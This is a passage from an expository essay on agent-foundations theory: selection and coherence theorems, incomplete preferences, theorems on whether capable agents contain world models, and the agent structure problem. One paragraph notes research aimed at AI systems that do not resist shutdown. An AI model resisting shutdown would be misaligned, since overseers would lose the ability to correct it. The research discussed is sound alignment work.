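Tossing a coin between the first two plans yields 4 on average if there is a frost and 7 if there isn't, so it dominates heating half the night. Heating half the night is also not the best plan at any probability of frost. Heating all night has the highest expected utility if the chance of frost is above 3 in 7, and leaving the heater off does if the chance is below that. The theorem generalizes this connection. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, its policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability.

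An observer can work out probabilities from the choices of an agent that wastes nothing. In a comment on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth compares this to using option prices to work out a market's probabilities for the future price of the underlying share.

A selection theorem typically assumes part of the type signature and derives the rest. For coherence theorems, Wentworth fills in the three parts like this:

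| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Representation | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| Interfaces | Both apply to the outcomes of bets, which the environment specifies. Observations update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and the agent puts out the action with the highest expected utility |
| Embedding | The agent touches the environment only through the bets. The utility function and the distribution need only reproduce the agent's behavior |

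The last row is the weakest because, like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, it leaves the agent's internal workings open. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds that the usual argument assumes a resource that agents can spend and observers can measure. Money is such a resource, but reproductive fitness is a label biologists apply to organisms, not a physical quantity. A better theorem would also derive the resource instead of assuming it.

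### From undominated to selected

Wentworth counts the complete class theorem as a selection theorem, although it isn't about evolution, training or any other process. He does so because every dominated strategy has an alternative that does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Other things being equal, selection should favor the alternative.

To predict anything about evolved or trained systems, one must also assume that the process penalizes the loss in question and can reach the better strategy. A grower with circular preferences loses nothing if no trader exploits them, and natural selection cannot reach even a superb design if all nearby designs are bad.

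In his analysis of selection theorems as evidence, Adam Shimi distinguishes a selection criterion, such as never accepting a sure loss, from a selection mechanism, such as natural selection or the gradual adjustment of a neural network in training. Most existing theorems use criteria, so before applying one to a real system, someone has to show that a mechanism enforces the criterion there. Researchers can test such a claim, for example by sampling many systems that survive selection and counting how many have the predicted property. Shimi also notes that assuming a wide range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, because more situations expose an agent's flaws, but harder to apply, because the real world has to contain those situations.

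Shimi also argues that the existing theorems constrain only behavior, while Wentworth hopes for theorems about internal structure, which would help with the agent structure problem. Such theorems could show only what is probable, since selection will sometimes find a system that succeeds without the expected structure.

Wentworth's follow-up post therefore looks for properties of the designs that selection can find and keep. A broad optimum still works after small changes to the design, such as mutations, and a robust one still works after small changes to the environment. Wentworth conjectures that such designs tend to be modular, meaning their parts affect one another only in limited ways. In simulations, modular systems evolved when the goals varied in a modular way, which is some evidence for the conjecture.

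One of the mathematical arguments for the conjecture seems to be backwards. Wentworth measures the breadth of an optimum by the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives. For two parameters that each have curvature 1 and interact with strength c, the determinant is 1 − c². Wentworth concludes that the peak is broadest when c is zero. But the area of the region around the peak where performance stays good is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. Raising c from 0 to 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes that region two thirds larger. The conjecture may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

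### The case for the program

Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) fits a number of known results into the framework, including the coherence theorems, the Kelly criterion for sizing bets, and theorems about when a regulator needs a model of what it regulates. These results seem to support similar conclusions. Wentworth takes the resemblance as a sign of deep unifying principles, and is optimistic partly for this reason.

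These theorems agree on expected utility partly because several of them assume something close to it, which makes their agreement less impressive. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley reviews the results that alignment researchers usually cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not refer to losses or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that some bets guarantee a loss. For instance, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it freezes, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, is sure to lose 20 cents. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, so a person with coherent probabilities can still have circular preferences. The complete class theorem covers both losses and choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

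A practical argument for the program is that many people can work on it in parallel. Each theorem can address one aspect of agents, such as the form of their goals, and researchers can then combine theorems to narrow down the possible type signatures. Combining them works only if they can apply to the same system. For example, Wentworth's theorem about agents with internal state does not include uncertainty, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences, which such agents may lack. Joining the two would require a new theorem.

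Wentworth also thinks that newcomers need little preparation, and suggests some approaches for them. One is to take a pattern from biology, such as that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and look for a general theorem that explains it. Another is to apply an existing theorem to a real system, see where it fails and repair it. Wentworth has used the second approach with some success, although few other people have taken up the program.

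Wentworth expects the core ideas to eventually merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", or even just one, but says that the program would be useful even if they didn't. On AXRP, Wentworth compared the situation to that of Isaac Newton, who had to work out force, mass and acceleration together and could tell that the concepts were right because a simple equation connected them. Intelligence, optimization and world models might turn out to be related in a similar way, but no equation connects them so far.

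The forum user DragonGod, in a review published with *Selection Theorems*, prefers an analogy with the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts ten items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of those that remain. This bound holds for every such method on every computer, including ones nobody has invented yet. DragonGod hopes that selection theorems will also remain valid when AI developers change their architectures and training methods. However, computer scientists had an exact definition of a comparison before they proved the bound, and the theory of agents still lacks many of the definitions it needs.

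### Markets, committees and contracts

Wentworth used stock markets as a counterexample to the coherence theorems. Economists have shown that a market as a whole doesn't generally behave as if it maximized a utility function, although the theorems imply that it should, because traders quickly remove any chance of free money.

For example, suppose a market consists of two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. The first keeps 80 percent of their wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the second does the reverse. If they are equally rich, Apple and Google shares have the same price. If the first trader owns three quarters of the wealth, 65 percent of the market's wealth is in Apple, and an Apple share is worth about 1.86 Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases, but the trades it will accept depend on which trader has become richer. The usual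 theorems do not allow for this kind of internal state.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed replacing the single utility function with a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. On this view, a person might be better described as several negotiating subagents than as one maximizer.

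Four years later, Wentworth changed sides. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, has the two of them sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose two people share a pizza and are sometimes offered a randomly chosen one in its place, which either of them can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one or the other will veto any swap between anchovy and either of those. No utility function fits the pair's choices, because a lack of preference would mean equal utility, and anchovy can't have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, whose utilities must differ.

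The vetoes can block trades that would benefit both people. John could agree to accept anchovy in place of mushroom if David agreed to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. Suppose John's concession would turn 5 percent of their pizzas from mushroom into anchovy, and David's would turn 20 percent from anchovy into pepperoni. David would gain 0.1 and lose 0.2 on average, so he would refuse to sign. If they instead randomize the contract so that David's concession takes effect with probability one in four, each concession affects 5 percent of pizzas on average. They get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom 5 percent of the time, and both gain 0.05.

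When both concessions apply, the pair ranks the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which matches the order given by the sum of their utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until they act like a single utility maximizer. They credit the idea to Nate Soares and present the argument as a sketch. The argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. If it holds for real markets, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

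### Do agents need complete preferences?

The question matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley defends such preferences with the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them choose the egg, so Thornley calls their lack of preference a preferential gap instead.

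An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid money pumps by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, the person could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Their preferences allow both swaps but don't require them to make both. Thornley proved that the policy blocks every such pump and never forces the agent to act against its preferences, assuming that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them.

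The committee's veto rule does worse. In a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley considers an agent that could trade A for B and then B for an improved version of A. If the agent trades only for options it strictly prefers, it refuses the first trade and misses the improvement.

Wentworth, Lorell and Thornley all criticize the veto rule, but they repair it differently. Wentworth and Lorell complete the agent's preferences, while Thornley leaves them incomplete and changes how the agent chooses. Thornley's guarantee does not cover the pizza example, where the offers are random. If an agent loses out because it could not foresee an offer, Thornley would blame its ignorance, not its preferences. That reply is fair in a debate about rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting what selection will produce, since evolution and training penalize a loss whatever caused it.

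Thornley's title started a separate argument about what counts as a coherence theorem. Thornley means a proof that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered with a small theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip ever costs the agent money, its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that ruling out cycles is far from enough to establish expected utility maximization. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every move. Shah conceded that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, called the definition "pretty weird", and concluded that they agreed on the underlying facts. *Let's look for coherence theorems*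 made the disputed claim more precise and proved that it is false in general.

### Do coherent agents have goals?

An older objection of Shah's would apply even if every agent had complete preferences. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it actually does, and 0 to all others. One can construct such a function for any behavior, so maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

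*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah, saying that an agent that fails to maximize expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own standards.

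Selection theorems include an extra premise about the selection process, which can supply what coherence lacks. If a training process scores a robot on how many boxes it stacks, the twitching robot fails, however coherent it is. But then the conclusion that trained systems pursue outcomes rests mainly on how people train them and only slightly on the theorem. Shah takes a similar position, saying in the exchange with Thornley that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI that don't depend on coherence.

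DragonGod doubts that "agent" is the right word for what selection produces. A language model trained only to predict text is a powerful product of selection, but it does not fit the usual picture of an agent, and theorems about agents might not apply to it. DragonGod would rather study "artifacts", meaning anything that an optimization process produces, from brains to sorting algorithms. Some theorems would predict the artifact from the objective, and others would infer the objective from the artifact. This approach would cover more systems, but a theorem that holds for both a brain and a sorting algorithm may not reveal much about either. Wentworth, however, uses "agency" loosely, for a cluster of concepts that includes optimization and world models.

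### A theory or a label

Selection theorems have no common premises from which the individual results follow, so they do not form a theory in the way thermodynamics does. Some of them even conflict. The complete class theorem assumes complete preferences, *Why Subagents?* drops that assumption, and *Why Not Subagents?* derives completeness from contracts. Wentworth's definition is also broad enough to include theorems that statisticians and economists proved decades earlier for other purposes, and grouping them together adds nothing to the results.

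The method for developing selection theorems is to find a real system that violates a theorem, identify the assumption that failed, and prove something better. The work on markets followed this method and produced new arguments, but not yet a rigorous theorem that covers internal state and uncertainty together. Wentworth did most of that work himself, so a stronger test is whether other people can use the method to prove something about an agent's internal structure. Such results are most likely to be found in the research on world models.

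## Theorems on whether capable agents must contain world models

A world model is information in an agent, or recoverable from it, that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that anything good enough at controlling its surroundings must have one. This line of work has more successive results than any other that fits Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem, so it is the best place to check whether such theorems build on one another.

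### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that nobody can control a complex system well without modeling it. They expected the result to give neurology a theoretical basis, because a brain regulates the organism's chances of survival.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. In a greenhouse, these could be the weather, the heater setting and the temperature inside. Regulation counts as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, meaning it is as predictable as it can be.

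Suppose a regulator sometimes heats on cold nights and sometimes doesn't, so the temperature varies. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that produces whichever temperature is more common overall. So an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes in the same state. Several actions may still lead to the same outcome, but choosing among them at random has no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state. When Conant and Ashby say that such a regulator is a model of the system, they mean only that its actions are a function of the system's states.

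By this definition, a heater stuck on full power is a model of the weather, as long as no other way of running it would make the temperature more predictable. A greenhouse that freezes to the same temperature every night counts as perfectly regulated. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state directly, so the regulator never has to infer it. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an unnecessarily complicated regulator can be optimal without being a model.

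The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024). In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that it has what "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper.

### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth repaired the theorem by letting the regulator see only evidence about the state and having it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it worked out the probability of each state from the evidence and then acted on those probabilities alone, but a regulator can behave this way without computing any probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* starts from this version and allows for random noise in the outcome.

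Wentworth's main result closes this gap by requiring the regulator to remember something. Suppose a grower hears a forecast in the evening, can keep only a short note about it, and decides at midnight whether to heat. If heating pays when the chance of frost is above 3 in 7, the note needs only one word. Now suppose the grower learns the price of fuel only at midnight, and it could put the break-even point anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. At some prices, a 20 percent chance of frost and a 30 percent chance call for different actions, so the note has to distinguish them. If the grower also keeps the note as short as possible, it will record the chance of frost and nothing else from the forecast.

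In general, the regulator's memory must correspond one to one with the probabilities it should assign to the system's states. The theorem assumes that the regulator decides optimally, receives its evidence before it knows the problem, and has the smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions. It also assumes enough possible problems to make every difference in probability matter. Unlike the coherence theorems, it is a result about a system's internal structure. However, few real systems decide optimally, and a system with extra memory could store the whole forecast.

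Decades earlier, in 1976, the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a result about a controller's internal parts, the internal model principle for linear systems. Suppose a greenhouse steadily loses 4 kilowatts of heat, and its heater supplies 2 kilowatts for every degree below the target. The temperature settles two degrees too low, because only an error of two degrees produces enough heat. Adding a part that accumulates past errors solves the problem, since the heat keeps increasing until the error is zero. That part can hold a constant output without any input, so it reproduces the pattern of the disturbance, a constant loss. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

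The principle applies when the controller must remove the error completely and keep doing so even if the greenhouse's properties change slightly. The model is a physical part of the controller, but it represents only the pattern of the disturbance. The principle is not well known even among engineers. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student reports that neither a friend nor a teacher in electrical engineering recognized it.

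### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to perform well after its environment changes. They represent the task as a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The decision affects the utility but none of the environment variables that the utility depends on. Diagnosis is a typical case, because naming a disease does not change which disease the patient has.

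The environment can then change through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which fix a variable or alter it in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by adding 5 degrees to every temperature. An intervention may also occur only with some probability. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain. After every change, its expected utility must be within δ of the best possible. A doctor faces a similar task when moving to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment.

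Richens and Everitt proved that the policies of such an agent determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model includes the arrows and probabilities for all variables that affect the utility, even ones the agent can't observe. It is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ, so weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the utility fluctuates but not its average.

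The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a grower heats when the chance of frost is above 3/7, and an observer wants to find the natural chance of frost, p. The observer tells the grower that a machine will cause frost with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, which makes the chance of frost q + (1 − q)p. If the grower starts heating when q reaches 2/7, then 2/7 + 5p/7 = 3/7, so p is 0.2. The observer can learn whether clouds affect frost by repeating this with the sky held clear and then held cloudy. Richens and Everitt's algorithm reconstructs the whole graph from such switching points.

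Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. However, it applies only to agents that can cope with every local intervention on every environment variable, which is a strong requirement. They expect that agents robust to fewer interventions must still know part of the causal structure, but they did not prove how much.

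### Achieving long goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose actions change the world, as most agents' actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem for such agents in *General agents contain world models*, which later papers also cite as *General agents need world models*.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic.

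The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these, and its depth is the length of the list. An agent satisfies a composite goal by satisfying any one of several sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

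The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all composite goals up to depth n, meaning that its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could reach. If the best policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 64 percent of the time.

An observer can then extract the transition probabilities by asking the agent to choose between bets. In the greenhouse, heating from cold succeeds with probability 0.9. To find this number, the observer sets a goal with two options. The agent must heat the greenhouse from cold ten times and have this succeed either at most k times or more than k times. It has to commit to an option with its first action, for instance by heating for "at most k" and waiting for "more than k". It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is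 choose the likelier option.

The observer repeats this for different values of k. The probability of at most eight successes is 0.26, and the probability of at most nine is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than k" up to k = 8 and switches at k = 9. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by 10, which gives an estimate of (9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.85. An agent with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because the alternatives are too unlikely to succeed. An agent with δ = 0.5 could wait until k = 10, and the estimate would then be 0.95.

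Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such estimates satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, P̂ is the estimate, n is the maximum depth of the goals, and δ is the failure rate. A goal with a hundred attempts has depth 201. With n = 201, P = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.034 of P. Even with δ = 0.9 it is within 0.095, so an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on long goals must still encode the probability fairly accurately. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.001 and δ = 0.2 it is 0.0035, more than three times P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

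The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals for the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If heating and waiting happened to have the same effects, every choice would be optimal, and nobody could infer the probabilities from what the agent chose. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure for estimating the probabilities from such an agent's choices can guarantee any limit on the error.

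Pursuing new goals also requires less knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose the state includes temperature and humidity. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they generally don't show whether temperature affects humidity within the same hour or humidity affects temperature. An agent that meets the 2024 theorem's conditions must know which.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and a depth of 200 or more, it was 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The average error still fell at about the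 predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works using only an agent's choices, even when the agent violates the theorem's assumptions. But it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model learn one, because these agents estimated an explicit model from their training data and used it to plan.

Richens and colleagues hope that overseers can extract world models from capable systems and use them to check whether plans are safe. The work required would be a serious obstacle, because the test environment already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

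### Random policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem left open what happens when an agent acts randomly or can't see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) studied both cases at Dovetail in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness weakens the theorem because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a coin always does at least half as well as possible, without knowing anything. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The proof uses the point where the agent starts to favor the other option, and the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. For P = 0.9, δ = 0.2 and a hundred attempts, the error bound is 0.059, compared with 0.034 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

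The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent. Such an agent can never tell where it is, but the goals have no deadline, so it can move at random until it happens to have made the required attempts. It only has to get the first choice between the two options right. Cifuentes points out that the agent may then achieve a goal without knowing it. The theorem would fail in this case if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and it might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

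This exposes a weakness that the original theorem also has. The goals in the proof are mostly questions about probabilities framed as tasks, and an agent could be very competent at ordinary tasks without answering such questions well.

Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent has to master. It is enough to compare a run of successes with a run of failures, as Richens and colleagues had done in their experiment. An optimal agent in the greenhouse would rather bet on 21 successful heatings in a row, which have a probability of 0.109, than on a single failure, which has a probability of 0.100. For 22 successes, the probability falls to 0.098 and the agent prefers the failure. These two choices imply that the true probability of a successful heating is between 0.897 and 0.901. More generally, Cifuentes proved that for agents that don't randomize, the error shrinks in proportion to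 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, which is faster than in the original theorem.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the limit on failure for every goal with a limit on average regret. This fits real agents better, since they usually fail at some goal, and it helps to explain why the 2025 experiment worked. If the better of two bets wins 90 percent of the time, an agent that always chooses the worse one has a relative regret of 0.89. If the better bet wins 55 percent of the time, the relative regret is only 0.18. Low average regret therefore requires an agent to get the clear cases right but allows mistakes in the close ones. However, the error bound no longer goes to zero as goals get longer, because a term proportional to the average regret remains.

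For partly observed environments, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. This avoids Cifuentes's problem of goals that the agent can't tell it has achieved. Simple bets still reveal little about the agent's probabilities, because an agent will bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. So Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

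Nayebi also proved a theorem about memory. Suppose the thermometer reads 10 degrees on two evenings, but the heater works on one and is faulty on the other, so the probability that it will warm the greenhouse is 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. If the agent's memory is in the same state on both evenings, it has to bet the same way, and it wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 90 percent, a relative regret of 0.44. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two evenings. This resembles Wentworth's result about the grower's note but doesn't require optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory.

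If the right bets depend on which of several regimes an agent is in, the agent has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to basic functions of emotion, which goes too far, because a thermostat with separate summer and winter settings would also have such a variable. Nayebi does stress that such conclusions depend on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its tasks never test.

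### What "contains" means, and what has accumulated

The word "contains" in the titles covers several different claims.

| Result | What the system must do | What it then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Make outcomes as predictable as possible, in the simplest way | One fixed action for each state |
| Wentworth's repair | Decide optimally with the smallest possible memory | A memory that matches the probabilities of the system's states |
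| Internal model principle | Cancel a persistent disturbance, even if the controlled system changes slightly | A part that reproduces the disturbance's pattern |
| Richens and Everitt | Keep regret low after every local intervention | Policies from which an observer can compute a causal model |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | Achieve long goals with a limited failure rate | Choices from which an observer can compute transition probabilities |
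| Nayebi | Bet well on average | Choices that reveal probabilities, and a memory that separates situations calling for opposite bets |

Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The information must be somewhere in the system because the agent's choices depend on it, but whether it forms a distinct internal part is a separate question that is central to the agent structure problem.

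Early researchers mostly developed their results afresh. Wentworth repaired Conant and Ashby's theorem directly, but Richens and Everitt cited both works and then used different definitions and a different proof. Since 2025, researchers have built on each other's results. Cifuentes used the goals and several lemmas from Richens and colleagues and removed two of their assumptions. Nayebi used the same goals with a weaker condition on regret, then turned to bets about observations, and thanked Cifuentes for comments on a draft. Nayebi also cites two other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, for fully observed environments.

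The new results come only partly from Wentworth's program. Nayebi calls them selection theorems and cites Wentworth for the idea, but the central technique, inferring probabilities from an agent's choices between bets, came from the DeepMind papers, and the 2024 theorem uses causal influence diagrams. Like the coherence theorems, the new results leave out the evolution or training that would produce a capable agent.

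## The agent structure problem

Two programs can behave identically and still work differently. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one by one and puts each in its place among the earlier ones. Quicksort picks an item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and then does the same with each group. Both always produce the same sorted list, so nobody can tell from the results which one was used. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* (2024) uses sorting programs like these to explain the difference between a system's behavior and its structure.

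The theorems about world models have premises about behavior, and most of them also have conclusions only about behavior. The agent structure problem is the question of when good behavior implies a particular internal structure, with a world model, a planner and a representation of values.

Altair explained the connection to safety in a 2024 talk, *What "structure" is and why it matters*. Data centers use huge amounts of computing power for tasks like serving images, and nobody thinks those are the dangerous systems. People who warn about AI usually have in mind something inside the system, such as a goal or a search through possible plans, which they contrast with "just a bunch of heuristics". Altair thinks these intuitions are mostly right but wants a mathematical version of them.

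### From Garrabrant's question to Wentworth's

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the problem, within agent foundations, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, and left both terms for others to define. The difficulty is finding definitions that make the answer yes without making it trivial. The answer would be trivial, for instance, if agent-like behavior were defined as behavior that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

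In the longer version of the question, Garrabrant also allowed the architecture to be outside the system itself, either in the program's causal history or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. This makes a yes answer more plausible but much less useful for judging AI systems. Every AI system has human engineers in its causal history, so the claim would be true of it whatever its internal structure.

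Wentworth's version requires the structure to be inside the system. After Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof, Wentworth explained in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) what would count as a solution. The premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of the states they could be in. A delivery network does something like this when it gets each parcel to the right door despite storms and road closures. The desired conclusion is that such a system contains a world model and a search process with high probability, approaching 1 as the system gets larger or steers more powerfully.

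Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part that accepts any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan. It doesn't have to list every possible action. The world model takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process. Apart from random noise, each part must exchange information with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. Wentworth expresses this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side statistically independent of those on the other.

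Wentworth gives no credit for results about behavior alone, which excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. A solution must also allow for hidden states in the environment. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues would fail both requirements, since it concerns the agent's choices and assumes the agent sees the whole state.

A proof may use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work for every such framework. Wentworth expected people to try to disprove the claim with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has some nontrivial property. That would not be enough, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. This standard is reasonable for a vague claim, but it makes the claim hard to refute. When Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, asked whether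 one counterexample would be enough, Wentworth replied that it might only show that the problem statement had left something out.

### Altair's formalization

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) tried to specify what a theorem would have to be about. The post came out of Altair's part-time project with six teammates at AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers.

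The formalization starts with two coupled machines, a policy with a memory and an environment with a state. At each step the environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment updates its state. Each observation or action is a single bit. The setup assumes a Cartesian boundary, which Altair accepts because the embedded version seems much harder.

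The problem also requires an environment class and a policy class. The environment class contains all the worlds in which the policy might operate. These worlds share one set of possible states so that performance can be compared across them. The policy class contains the candidate systems. Its definition must give each policy an internal structure as well as a pattern of responses, for example by treating policies as programs in some language.

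A performance measure assigns a number to each policy π, based on what happens up to time t when π runs in each environment. The most natural choice is expected utility, perhaps with more weight on simpler environments. A policy can score well on this measure without calculating any utilities, so the measure does not assume that high-scoring policies have agent structure.

The filter keeps a policy only if its performance is within δ of the ideal and its description is at most n bits long. The limit n must be large enough to include at least one real agent, because a very short program can't do well in many environments. Altair sets the performance threshold relative to the ideal because a policy can take only finitely many sequences of actions by time t, so a filter that required an ever higher score would eventually exclude every policy.

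The last object is struct(π), the degree of agent structure, which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table. Altair hopes to find a function ε such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

For a fixed n, ε should go to zero as t grows and δ shrinks. The post has δ going to infinity, which must be a slip because δ is the distance from ideal performance. With such a function, one could calculate the minimum agent structure a neural network must have from its size, running time and performance. Altair acknowledges that the limit may hold for only some of the variables, or that some policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure.

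Altair points out that this is not yet a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be definitely true or false. The environment class, the policy class, the performance measure, the ideal agent and the degree of agent structure still need definitions. Altair has specified only what kind of object each one is. For example, struct takes a policy and returns a number between 0 and 1, but there is no rule for calculating that number.

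That rule is probably the hardest part. In the talk, Altair hoped to get it from algorithmic information theory, which measures how long a program has to be to produce a given object. The distance between two algorithms might then be a number of bits. Such a measure should count insertion sort written with loops and insertion sort written with recursion as nearly the same, and quicksort as different. A raw count of bits would not easily distinguish these cases, because all three programs are so short that describing any of them from scratch takes few bits.

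### Look-up tables and wall followers

Altair considered whether near-optimal behavior implies agent structure and answered, "Naively the answer is no". The reason is the standard counterexample, a giant look-up table. It has a row for every possible sequence of observations, and each row gives the best action. The table behaves perfectly but has no planner.

The limit on description length is meant to exclude such tables. With one bit per observation, there are more than a billion possible sequences of 30 observations. The number doubles with each further step, so the full table eventually exceeds any fixed n. Altair also suggests requiring robustness, since a finite table has no rows for the new situations in a larger environment class.

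In *Ruling out lookup tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood, one of Altair's teammates, worked out how much testing it takes to show that a program isn't a lookup table. He counts a program as a table if it stores a separate code for each input and output. If the table has N different entries, the codes take up at least N log₂ N bits. Suppose a box contains a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. A table of that size could hold at most about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 pairs of input and output. If the box gives the right output for more than 31,500 test inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, it isn't using a table.

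Harwood calls this a "(very weak!) selection theorem", which is fair, since it shows only that the box does not contain one particular structure. Commenters objected that most real programs combine calculation with tables. For instance, a program could find the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. Harwood replied that such a program has still captured something about the function, because it can handle numbers not stored in it.

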